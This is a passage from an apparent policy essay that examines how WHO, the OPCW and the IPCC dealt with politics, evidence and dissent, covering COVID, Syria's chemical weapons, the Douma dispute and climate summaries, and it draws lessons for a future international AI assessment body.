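A particle on WHO's dividing line could therefore drift through a room for half an hour. Outbreaks also pointed to airborne spread. On 10 March 2020, 61 members of a choir in Washington state met to practise, and one of them had symptoms. Health officials later identified 52 confirmed or probable infections among the other 60, which is hard to explain by droplets that fall within a metre.

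In July 2020, 239 scientists supported an open letter asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread. WHO then accepted that it could not rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. It described the route more clearly in April 2021, but its website did not plainly use the word "airborne" until that December, some 21 months after WHO had denied that the virus spread this way. In the meantime, shops and schools spent heavily on disinfecting surfaces and paid too little attention to opening windows.

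WHO's officials worried that advice calling for better masks might empty hospitals of them. In early February Tedros had warned of delays of four to six months in the supply of masks and protective suits. It was also difficult to collect live virus from the air, so much of the evidence for airborne spread was indirect. These were reasons for WHO to say it didn't yet know whether the virus was airborne, but they didn't justify flatly denying it and labelling the denial a fact.

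WHO relied heavily on advisers from hospital infection control, who were used to demanding strong proof of airborne spread, and it was slow to listen to physicists and engineers who study how particles move. No government had an obvious interest in the resulting error, and China had not withheld the data that would have corrected it, so protecting an agency from its member states would not prevent this kind of mistake. An AI agency would need specialists who disagree with each other, and a way for outsiders to force it to reconsider.

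### The search for the origin

In May 2020 WHO's members also asked it to find out where the virus came from. WHO had to negotiate the terms of the study with China, and Chinese scientists did most of the initial research. An international team of 17 arrived in Wuhan in January 2021, more than a year after the first cases, to work with 17 Chinese experts. The international team spent four weeks there, including two weeks in quarantine.

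The joint WHO-China report of March 2021 judged it "likely to very likely" that the virus had passed from bats to people through another animal, and "extremely unlikely" that it had come from a laboratory accident. The team had asked for the raw data on 174 patients from December 2019 but received only summaries. It also had no means of auditing the laboratories whose role it was assessing.

Peter Ben Embarek, the WHO scientist who led the international team, later told Danish television that his Chinese colleagues had at first wanted the report not to mention a laboratory leak. He said they accepted a mention on condition that the report did not recommend further studies of that possibility. This is more serious than WHO's praise for China in January 2020, because experts negotiated the wording of a scientific judgement with people who answered to a government with a stake in the result.

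This time Tedros objected publicly on the day the report came out, saying that the team had struggled to get raw data and that the laboratory hypothesis needed more investigation. WHO proposed a second phase that included audits of Wuhan's laboratories, and China rejected it in July 2021. That refusal is evidence for those who defend flattering China to get access, although by then China had been withholding the data for well over a year despite the flattery.

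WHO then set up a permanent 27-member advisory group on the origins of new diseases. In early 2023 Chinese researchers briefly uploaded genetic data from swabs they had taken at Wuhan's Huanan market in early 2020. Foreign scientists who downloaded the data found DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in some swabs that also contained traces of the virus. This showed that susceptible animals had been at the market, but could not show that any were infected. Tedros said China should have shared the data three years earlier.

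The advisory group reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence pointed to the virus having spread from animals, either directly from bats or through another species, but it did not rule out a laboratory accident. China had not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information on the animals sold at the markets, or records of the work and safety conditions in Wuhan's laboratories. The group was right to leave the question open. The IAEA did the same about Iran's uranium, and in both cases the government that withheld the evidence also benefits from the uncertainty. The origin of the virus becomes harder to establish with time, because the market's animals are gone and the missing records may never turn up.

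### What governments changed, and what they refused

The Panel wanted WHO to have the authority to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to visit sites at short notice, with standing visas for its experts. Health Policy Watch also lists a proposal to limit the Director-General to a single seven-year term, so that they would not have to seek re-election by states they might need to criticise.

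Governments adopted none of these. Their amendments to the Regulations, agreed in June 2024 and in effect from September 2025, added a "pandemic emergency" as a higher level of alarm and created a committee to help countries carry out their duties. The new level addresses the confusion over terms in early 2020, but WHO's experts still need an invitation. The United States rejected the amendments.

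In May 2025 WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement, after a committee vote of 124 in favour, none against and 11 abstentions. It covers preparation, research and supplies, and states that WHO gains no power to order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans. Its central bargain is that countries quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens and in return get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies make from them. Participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20% of their production during a pandemic emergency, donating at least half of that share.

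The members left the details to an annex. WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026) says the Agreement cannot open for signature without it. Negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that they finished a ninth round on 13 November, still without a text, and scheduled three more for early 2027. The new target is May 2027, seven years after governments first asked for a review of the pandemic.

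Developing countries want binding promises before they hand over samples, because rich countries bought up most of the early vaccines in 2021. Richer countries with large drug industries want fast access and light conditions. The European Union's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned in September that ideological polarisation could wreck the deal (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, gives a calmer account of that month's round. Delegates were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part and what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", and several saw no reason to rush.

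### Two outbreaks in 2026

The cruise ship *Hondius* left Ushuaia, Argentina, on 1 April 2026, and a passenger died on board ten days later. Some of the other passengers disembarked at Saint Helena in the South Atlantic and flew home. Homeland Security Newswire's *Hantavirus at Sea* (2026) reports that WHO did not hear about the illness until 2 May, when the United Kingdom reported it. By then, 21 days after the first death, passengers were spread across several continents.

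The cause was the Andes hantavirus, which usually comes from rodents but can occasionally pass between people. WHO rated the global risk as low within days and informed the 12 countries whose nationals had got off at Saint Helena (Donmez, 2026, *WHO says hantavirus outbreak on cruise ship not expected to trigger large*). They included the United States, which considers itself to have left the organisation. Maria Van Kerkhove, a senior WHO epidemiologist, told reporters that this was not the start of another COVID pandemic, and she was right. WHO's *Hantavirus outbreak linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-locations* (2026) reports that by early July there had been 13 cases and three deaths, all the confirmed cases had travelled on the ship, and every known contact had completed 42 days of monitoring. WHO handled the outbreak well, but the virus does not spread easily.

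Ebola was a much harder test. On 15 May 2026 a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed an outbreak in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, after four health workers had died within four days, according to WHO Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*. The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the more familiar Ebola virus, and it had no approved vaccine or treatment. Tedros declared a PHEIC on 17 May after consulting the health ministers of Congo and neighbouring Uganda. He was the first Director-General to do so without waiting for an Emergency Committee to meet, according to his remarks published by WHO (2026). The Regulations had allowed this since 2005 if the affected state agreed, so the main change was the willingness to use the power. The committee later rated the risk as high in the region and low worldwide, according to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak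 is a deadly regional threat*.

WHO raised the alarm over Ebola in Congo and Uganda quickly, but the outbreak was detected late. *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (Business Today, 2026) reports 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Congo on the day before the declaration, so the virus had probably been spreading unnoticed for weeks. Uganda stopped its outbreak, and by the committee's second meeting in August it had found no new cases since 16 July (WHO, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). In Congo, however, WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths across eight provinces by 17 November.

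Uganda had only a few imported cases to contain at first, while Congo's outbreak began in a region with armed conflict, so the two governments faced different tasks. On 27 November WHO (2026) updated its recommendations and called for better security and faster research, but it has no troops to protect health workers and cannot make the armed groups let them through.

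## Did the chemical weapons inspectors succeed in Syria?

The OPCW also sent inspectors into Syria during the civil war, when the government that had to admit them was the main suspect in the chemical attacks. The inspectors verified the destruction of every chemical the government declared. But the government had hidden other chemical weapons, and its air force went on using sarin and chlorine.

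### The deal of 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. The United States threatened air strikes against the government of President Bashar al-Assad, which blamed the rebels for the attack. Russia, Assad's ally, then proposed that he give up his chemical weapons, and settled the terms with the United States in September. *OPCW reinstates Syria’s rights under Chemical Weapons Convention*, from the Russian state agency TASS, credits only Russia's intervention. L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* also mentions the threat of American strikes, without which Assad would have had little reason to agree.

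Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and on 27 September the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026). The resolution gave OPCW personnel the right to immediate access to any site they had grounds to think important. It also threatened measures if Syria did not comply, but imposing them would require another vote, which Russia could veto.

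Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The OPCW had no ships or destruction plants of its own, so others did the physical work:

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Destroying empty munitions and production equipment | Syrian personnel |
| Packing the chemicals and trucking them to the port of Latakia | The Syrian government |
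| Carrying them out of Syria | Danish and Norwegian cargo ships, with naval escorts from several countries, including Russia and China |
| Neutralising about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous chemicals | An American team on the ship *Cape Ray*, in the Mediterranean |
| Destroying the other chemicals and the ship's liquid waste | Plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States |
| Checking all of this | OPCW inspectors, in Syria as part of a joint mission with the UN |

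By 6 December 2013 inspectors had verified the destruction of all the unfilled munitions Syria had declared, according to Dawn's *All Syrian chemical weapons destroyed*. The most toxic chemicals were due to leave the country by the end of that month, but the last load did not leave Latakia until June 2014. Sio (2026), in *US envoy welcomes restoration of Syria's rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, dates the end of the destruction to August 2014, when the ship *Cape Ray* finished its work, though the plants on land did not finish theirs until January 2016.

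Removing a stockpile of this size during a civil war was a considerable achievement. Islamic State overran much of eastern Syria in 2014 and later used its own mustard gas, so it might have seized any chemicals left in the country.

### The gaps in Syria's declaration

In July 2014 the US Secretary of State, John Kerry, claimed that the deal had got 100% of the chemical weapons out of Syria. OPCW staff could confirm only that the *declared* chemicals had left. That year the agency set up a Declaration Assessment Team, which compared Syria's account of its programme with documents, interviews and laboratory samples, and asked the government to explain any discrepancies.

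The team and its successor raised 26 issues and resolved seven. The other 19 involved what the staff called large quantities of possibly undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions. The Director-General reported to the member states on Syria every month. The 149th report, the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (February 2026), states that inspectors have verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared but still cannot consider the declaration accurate and complete.

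The inspectors' difficulty resembled the IAEA's in Iraq before 1991, but the OPCW's staff knew that something was missing and kept reporting it. They also had stronger legal rights, at least on paper. Resolution 2118 promised them access, and the Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. This was the strongest inspection power the members had, but none of them used it in Syria. A government that did so would have had to name the right building, get inspectors to it through a war, and accept that finding nothing would help Assad.

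### Finding out who used the weapons

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, set up in 2014, could establish whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but it had no mandate for attribution, which means officially determining who used them. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia voting in favour, created a body to do this, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW.

The mechanism blamed Syrian government forces for four attacks, three with chlorine and one with sarin, and Islamic State for two with mustard gas. The sarin attack killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Investigators concluded that the sarin was most likely made with a precursor from Syria's original stockpile, because the impurities matched. The finding also cast doubt on Syria's declaration, because Syria was supposed to have given up all of its precursor three years earlier.

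Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions based on the mechanism's findings in February 2017. On 24 October 2017, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report came out, Russia vetoed an extension of the mechanism's mandate, saying it wanted to read the report first. After reading the report, Russia vetoed two more attempts to extend it in November, and the mandate expired.

Russia complained that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on samples handled by Assad's opponents. This was a real weakness, though the town was too dangerous to visit and the chemical match did not depend on the witnesses. A government that mainly wanted better evidence could have renewed the investigators' mandate and sent them to the town. Russia did offer a text that would have extended the mandate, but only if the investigators set aside their Khan Shaykhun finding until they had redone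 the work. In 2024 Russia also used its veto to close the panel on North Korea.

The OPCW's members got round the Security Council veto by using the Conference of the States Parties, where each member has one vote and none has a veto. Britain led the call for a special session, and on 27 June 2018 the Conference voted by 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's own staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia argued that the Convention gave the OPCW no such power and that only the Security Council could grant it. The majority relied on the Conference's duty to review compliance and promote the treaty's purpose, which is a reasonable reading, though the Convention does not mention attributing attacks.

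The Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019. It isn't a court and cannot formally find a state in non-compliance. In April 2020 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. Abdulghany notes in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights* that the chlorine attack hit the town's hospital. In later reports, the team blamed Syrian forces for further chlorine attacks and Islamic State for a mustard gas attack.

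In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare all its remaining chemical weapons, and resolve the open questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of this, and on 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended its rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the OPCW, a penalty the OPCW had never imposed on a member before. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Votes Suspend Syria's Rights* reports 87 votes in favour and 15 against, including Russia and China, with 34 abstentions.

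The penalty for the gas attacks was mild and came four years after them. Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents. The 2018 vote had allowed the OPCW to identify who was responsible for attacks, work that Russia had blocked in the Security Council, but the OPCW's members could not restore the sanctions.

### The Douma dispute

On 7 April 2018, during a government offensive against the rebel-held city of Douma, dozens of people died in an apartment building with a yellow gas cylinder on its roof. Another cylinder lay on a bed in a nearby building. The United States, Britain and France blamed Assad and bombed Syrian targets a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached either building. Syria and Russia said the rebels had staged the scene. All five governments had a strong interest in the inspectors' findings.

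The Fact-Finding Mission went to Syria five times between April and October 2018. In its final report of 1 March 2019, it found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon in Douma. It found no nerve agent. The mission had no authority to name a culprit, but only the government's side had aircraft over Douma, so deciding whether the cylinders found there had fallen from the air came close to naming one.

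Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector and engineer, compared the damage to the cylinders and the roofs with what he would expect from a fall. In an assessment dated 27 February 2019, he concluded that it was more probable that someone had placed both cylinders by hand than that they had fallen. The Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of academics sceptical of Western accounts of the war, published the assessment on its website in May 2019.

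A second inspector, who had helped draft the mission's interim report, also dissented. WikiLeaks later published a June 2018 email in which he complained that an edited draft misrepresented the evidence for chlorine. It also published notes from a meeting that month at which toxicologists doubted that chlorine could explain the victims' symptoms.

The attribution team re-examined the case and concluded in January 2023 that at least one Syrian air force helicopter, flying from Dumayr airbase, had dropped the two cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40 (OPCW, 2023). The first ruptured on the roof of the three-storey building and quickly released chlorine in very high concentrations, killing 43 people whom the team could name. The second broke through the roof of an uninhabited building, leaked slowly, and mildly affected the first people to arrive.

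### Does the Douma conclusion hold?

The critics argue on engineering grounds that a heavy cylinder falling from a helicopter through a concrete roof might be expected to show more damage than these did, and that it seems odd for one to end up on a bed. Henderson also thought an explosion, perhaps from a mortar round, might have made the hole in the first roof.

The Fact-Finding Mission put the question to three outside experts, in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. They modelled the impact on computers and found the damage consistent with a fall. They thought an explosion was unlikely to have made the hole because the usual fragment marks were missing. The roof had slowed the cylinder found in the bedroom before it struck the floor and changed direction. The attribution team reviewed the experts' assessments, ran its own simulations and used cylinder drop tests. It also considered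 other ways the cylinders could have got there. Its report answers the engineering objection better than the 2019 report did because it works through the hypothesis that someone staged the scene.

The symptoms are harder to reconcile with the official account. Chlorine has a strong smell, so people usually have time to run, yet many of the dead lay close together, some with foam at their mouths, as if they had collapsed quickly. Critics also point out that the mission's final report left out the June meeting with the toxicologists.

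The likeliest answer is that the concentration was far higher than in most chlorine attacks, which happen outdoors. A rough calculation shows that this is physically possible. Suppose that a cylinder released 100 kg of chlorine. A mole of chlorine weighs 71 g and, as a gas at room temperature, takes up about 24 litres:

100,000 g ÷ 71 g × 24 litres ≈ 34,000 litres, or 34 cubic metres

If the building held 1,500 cubic metres of air, the gas would have made up about 2.3% of it, or 23,000 parts per million. Around 1,000 parts per million can kill within minutes, so even a tenth of the gas would have been enough. Chlorine is also about two and a half times as heavy as air, so gas released at the top of a building would sink towards people sheltering below from the bombing. This does not prove that it happened that way, but it greatly weakens the objection that chlorine acts too slowly to kill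 people where they stand.

The critics' remaining technical point concerns the chlorinated chemicals in samples from the buildings. Some were present only in tiny amounts, and household bleach can leave similar residues. To compare a gas release with a staged one, the attribution team used data on 70 samples and had laboratories search their results again for particular chemicals. It also reviewed more than 19,000 files and 66 witness statements. It followed up the alternative scenarios that Syria and other states had suggested, but obtained no concrete information to support them.

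The team was also seriously handicapped because Syria never let it visit the sites. In 2021 Syria told the OPCW that an attack on a military base had destroyed both cylinders, which OPCW staff had asked it not to move. The team also took information from member states, some of which had bombed Syria over Douma. Still, Syria has little basis to complain that the team worked from records, since it refused access and lost the main evidence. After Assad fell, medics from Douma told the news agency AFP that his officials had pressured them into denying the chemical attack.

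The conclusion looks sound because the engineering, chemical and witness evidence all support it. It also fits a wider pattern, since investigators have tied Syrian helicopters to chlorine cylinders in several other places. The OPCW's February 2026 report describes one such finding, issued that January, about an attack at Kafr Zeita in October 2016 that injured 35 named people. However, "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require.

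### Did the OPCW handle the dissent well?

Whether the OPCW treated its dissenting inspectors properly is a separate question from whether it was right about Douma. Its main public response was an inquiry into the leak, which external investigators carried out under the OPCW's deputy head. The resulting *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls the two men Inspectors A and B.

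The inquiry found that Henderson, Inspector A, was not a member of the Fact-Finding Mission and had played only a minor supporting role. It said he had asked outside companies about an engineering study without permission, and the mission's leader then told him to stop. He went ahead anyway with the help of university professors, misleading them into thinking the OPCW had officially hired them. He gave them a USB drive containing highly protected files, and showed his paper to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. The inquiry also found that Inspector B had never left the command post in Damascus because he lacked the training for field work. He had agreed in writing to the published interim report, and after leaving the OPCW in August 2018, he kept discussing confidential material with its staff.

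The OPCW's best reply to both men is that most of the analysis took place in the seven months after they had stopped working on the case. Neither had seen the outside experts' studies, many of the interviews or many of the laboratory results, so their dissent deserves less weight than a conclusion based on the whole file.

But the inquiry dealt with secrecy, and it called Henderson's paper a personal document without discussing whether his reasoning about the cylinders was wrong. Its own account also makes his role look less minor, since his superiors had assigned him to list the protected information on the cylinders and work out what further studies would need. Henderson told an informal meeting of Security Council members in January 2020 that the people who had gone to Douma had mostly lost their say in the final report. He and his colleague had refused to cooperate with the inquiry, so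 its account of them is one-sided. The investigators did not find enough evidence that either man had passed the paper to the website.

Fernando Arias, then the Director-General, said the two were not whistle-blowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. That may be fair, but insulting them did not show where the engineering had gone wrong. The OPCW could have removed anything secret from the dissent and published it in 2019 with a point-by-point answer. Instead, readers learned of the argument from leaks and waited until 2023 for a full reply.

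Governments made matters worse by taking sides. Russia gave Henderson a platform because his view suited it. In October 2020, Western members of the Security Council stopped José Bustani from speaking on the dissenters' behalf. Bustani was the OPCW's first head, and the United States had pushed him out in 2002. These events do not show that a government dictated the finding on Douma, but they do show that an agency badly needs a routine procedure for recording disagreement before a crisis turns each dissenter into one side's ally. Specialists who test AI systems already disagree often about what their results mean, so an AI agency would need such a procedure from the start.

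### What turned up after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, promised to destroy whatever was left of the chemical weapons. OPCW teams returned in March 2025. They had a list of more than 100 places that might have been part of the programme, in addition to the 26 Syria had declared. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 locations, interviewed former weapons experts and received dozens of boxes of documents.

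The inspectors' work was difficult even with Syria's willing cooperation. In August 2025 Syrian experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo. Security conditions delayed the inspectors' visit until late January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, inspectors saw pieces that may have come from gas cylinders. The authorities opened an investigation. In March the OPCW had to pull its staff out of Syria because of the regional war that followed the American and Israeli attack on Iran.

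Inspectors made a breakthrough in May, when they reached several priority sites in the coastal and central regions. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (May 2026) records dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Samples from buried barrels at another site had already revealed chemical warfare agents. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta in 2013.

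These discoveries confirm the assessment team's judgement that the old declaration was incomplete. The team had said so for more than a decade, but until the government changed, it could not show anyone the missing weapons or do anything about them.

On 15 June 2026 Syria corrected its declaration, adding a production facility, two storage sites and munitions. Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) reports that Syria also declared a chemical used to make nerve agents. On 9 July the Executive Council restored the rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office, which Syria had lost in 2021. Qatar proposed the decision, 66 other states sponsored it, and the Council adopted it by consensus. The Council also approved a plan for verifying the destruction of unfilled munitions at Al Qutayfah, north of Damascus, and arrangements for inspecting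 two storage sites.

The Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) accurately describes the decision as a reward for constructive engagement. The Council did not certify that Syria's declaration was complete, and the investigations of past attacks continue. Abdulghany notes that 19 of the 26 issues were still open ten days before the decision. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only after the Director-General reported that it had met all the demands of July 2020. In May he had reported that it had met none of them in full.

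The members had first changed the test for restoring Syria's rights at the Conference in November 2025. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) let the Council restore them after considering "any progress made", and added that this set no precedent. This was a political decision, but the members took it openly and left the technical findings as they were. It also makes sense to treat a government that opens its sites differently from one that hid them. The drawback is that Syria no longer needs to complete the required work to get its vote back, and a future violator may cite the case despite the clause on precedent.

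Destruction began in August 2026 and became public on 3 September, when Syria and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, briefed the Security Council. OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under their supervision since 2014. The bombs were empty, so destroying them was easier than the work that remained.

In early November a team found what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to Syria's state news agency, SANA (2026). Land mines, Israeli air strikes on old weapons sites and the Assad government's destruction of records make it harder to establish what Syria once had. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told *Arms Control Today* that he did not believe a completely accurate declaration would ever be possible.

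## Can governments approve a scientific assessment without distorting it?

The OPCW's staff wrote their own reports on Syria, and governments then decided what to do about them. At the IPCC, governments help edit the summary for policymakers that comes with each long assessment, and few ministers or journalists read much beyond it.

### From outline to approved summary

An IPCC report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline that the member governments then approve. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected Bureau of climate experts selects from the nominees, who work unpaid. Outside experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments alone on the final draft of the summary. The 2014 report on mitigation (ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions) drew more than 38,000 comments over these rounds,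 and the IPCC later published the governments' comments on the final draft.

Delegates and authors then go through the summary line by line. Any government may propose a change to a sentence, and the scientists who wrote the relevant chapter explain whether their evidence supports it. Governments can question the wording and the choice of findings, but they can't alter scientific facts or add statements that contradict the science, according to Energy Daily's *IPCC must consider alternate policy views* (2014). Because the text needs consensus, a government that holds out can keep a true sentence out of the summary, although the authors can still block false ones. The chapters are less exposed to this pressure because governments accept them as a whole without editing each line.

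### What governments changed in 2014

Officials from 107 countries met in Berlin for six days in April 2014 to approve the mitigation summary. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), by a service that covers UN negotiations, gives an unusually full account of the bargaining. Some of the changes were as follows:

| Authors' draft | Objection | Approved text |
|---|---|---|
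| Burning fossil fuels caused 80% of the growth in emissions from 2000 to 2010 | Saudi Arabia wanted to cover 1970–2010 and drop the words "fossil fuels" | Fossil fuels and industrial processes caused about 78% of the growth from 1970 to 2010, and a similar share from 2000 to 2010 |
| Energy supply and industry caused about 75% of the growth from 2000 to 2010 | Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt opposed the focus on these sectors | Energy supply caused 47%, industry 30%, transport 11% and buildings 3% |
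| More than half of all carbon dioxide emitted since 1750, about 1,100 of 2,000 billion tonnes, came in the last 40 years | China questioned the authors' high confidence | About half came in the last 40 years (without the tonnages) |
| Keeping warming below 2°C would mean cutting emissions by 40–70% by 2050 | Several developing countries called the numbers prescriptive | The range stayed, with figures for less ambitious scenarios added |

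These edits did little harm. The sentence on sectors became more informative, since its 47% and 30% add up to roughly the draft's 75% and it also covers transport. "About half" is vaguer than 1,100 out of 2,000 (55%), but it isn't wrong. At China's suggestion, the delegates also deleted a warning that higher temperatures could not be ruled out. This loss was more serious, because people planning for a disaster need to know about unlikely bad outcomes.

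Rich countries also protected their interests. The United States objected to calling climate change a "global commons" problem, and some governments feared that the phrase would have legal implications. The phrase remained only in a footnote, which states that it has no legal implications.

The worst dispute was over how to group countries. The authors had used the World Bank's four income groups because income predicted a country's emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed. Several developing countries objected that the groups reflected income at a single date and ignored history. They also said that negotiators would use the figures in talks on the next climate agreement. Gupta, in *IPCC author slams report, especially summary*, relays press reports that these countries feared industrialised countries would use the graphs to play down their own historical responsibility.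 The fear was reasonable, because most of the recent growth in emissions had come from developing countries, while rich countries still emitted more per person.

After three days of talks, the authors offered to remove the word "income" everywhere except in a footnote on method. Some governments still refused. On the Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the session's chairs, proposed deleting the disputed figures, and the delegates agreed. The summary lost four of them:

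- carbon dioxide emissions by region
- greenhouse gas emissions by income group
- trends in those emissions by income group
- carbon dioxide from fossil fuels by income group, counted both where it was emitted and where people consumed the goods

The delegates also deleted two paragraphs and part of a third. One government then asked for at least a reference to the chapters that contained the deleted material. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt opposed this, and the delegates removed two existing chapter references. Germany tried and failed to restore a sentence from an earlier draft, which said that ten countries produced about 70% of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry. David Victor, one of the report's authors, told National Geographic (2014) that the governments objecting to the country groups included Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia.

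The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, compared the approved summary with a leaked draft and confirmed that the deleted material stayed in the 16-chapter report. Victor and his colleagues also published one of the missing charts in *Science* that July. So the evidence was still public, but the governments had removed it from the part of the report that officials were most likely to read.

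This was politicization. The objection about dates had some technical merit, because a country that was poor in 1980 and middle-income by 2010 would have all its earlier emissions counted in the middle-income group. But it doesn't explain the loss of the regional figure, since some objectors had suggested grouping countries by region. It also doesn't explain why readers shouldn't be told which chapters to consult, when the same governments were about to accept those chapters.

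### Does approval usually weaken the text?

The scientists in Berlin disagreed about how bad the session had been. In a blog post quoted by Carbon Brief, Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had coordinated one of the chapters, complained of changes made on "purely political, as opposed to scientific bases". His fellow author Charles Kolstad told National Geographic that it was gratifying how much the diplomats cared about the contents.

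One bad session can't show how approval usually affects a summary. Mach et al. (2016) compared eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments before and after governments approved them. All eight grew longer, and in the fourth assessment the average length rose from 5,572 to 7,270 words, or about 30%, excluding figures and tables. Some additions help, such as the breakdown by sector in 2014, while others are padding that obscures the main finding. Word counts don't show which additions are useful, and they miss deleted figures. The study is therefore good evidence that governments don't mainly cut text, but weaker evidence that their edits are harmless.

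Approval has also become slower. Governments took six days to approve the mitigation summary in 2014, but the session for its successor ran from 21 March to 4 April 2022, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 21 March* (2022). The 2022 session was online, which probably explains some of the difference.

### What do governments give in return?

The main argument for line-by-line approval is that a government can't easily disown a text it has accepted in public. This gives climate negotiators an agreed starting point, so they don't have to argue about whether the planet is warming. The approval process also forces officials to read the findings closely and question the people who wrote them. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that each of the first four IPCC assessments received credit for advancing the UN climate talks.

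Governments have sometimes withheld support from the IPCC's work after approving it, however. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, but two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC, along with dozens of other international bodies, even though earlier American governments had approved every one of its summaries. The IPCC is open to any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization and has no treaty to leave, so in practice the order means that American officials stop attending and contributing money. Approval seems to commit the officials who give it, and perhaps their ministers, but not the next government.

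A state can also delay an assessment without disputing any of its findings. In January 2024, governments began arguing about when the IPCC's seventh assessment should appear. The European Union and many small island states wanted the main reports by 2028, in time for the next five-yearly review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. India, Saudi Arabia and China were among those that wanted more time, arguing that a rushed schedule would make it harder for scientists and officials from developing countries to take part. That concern is fair, but a late report would also miss the review at which it could cause the most embarrassment. By the end of 2025, four IPCC meetings had failed to settle the timetable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from June 2026, describes approval as increasingly difficult because climate change has become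 politicized.

### An AI assessment with one final editor

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues proposed a "Commission on Frontier AI", with the IPCC in mind, to establish what scientists know about the risks. They warned that it would have to resist politicization and would have little research to assess. Two AI assessments now exist, and neither lets governments approve the text.

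The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the original procedure. The chair chooses the writers and makes the final decisions on content and wording. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, which meets at least twice to comment on drafts. If members still disagree with the near-final text, the chair must offer to record their views in a footnote or an appendix.

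If the IPCC had worked this way in 2014, Edenhofer could have kept the four figures and printed the objections underneath.

The second full report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), appeared in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts. It states that the independent experts had "full discretion" over its content. The advisers came from 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. China nominated one adviser. The United States had backed the first report but declined to back this one, and IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* does not include it in the list of advisers' countries. Its absence didn't delay publication or change the text, whereas a reluctant government at the IPCC can do both by taking part in the approval session.

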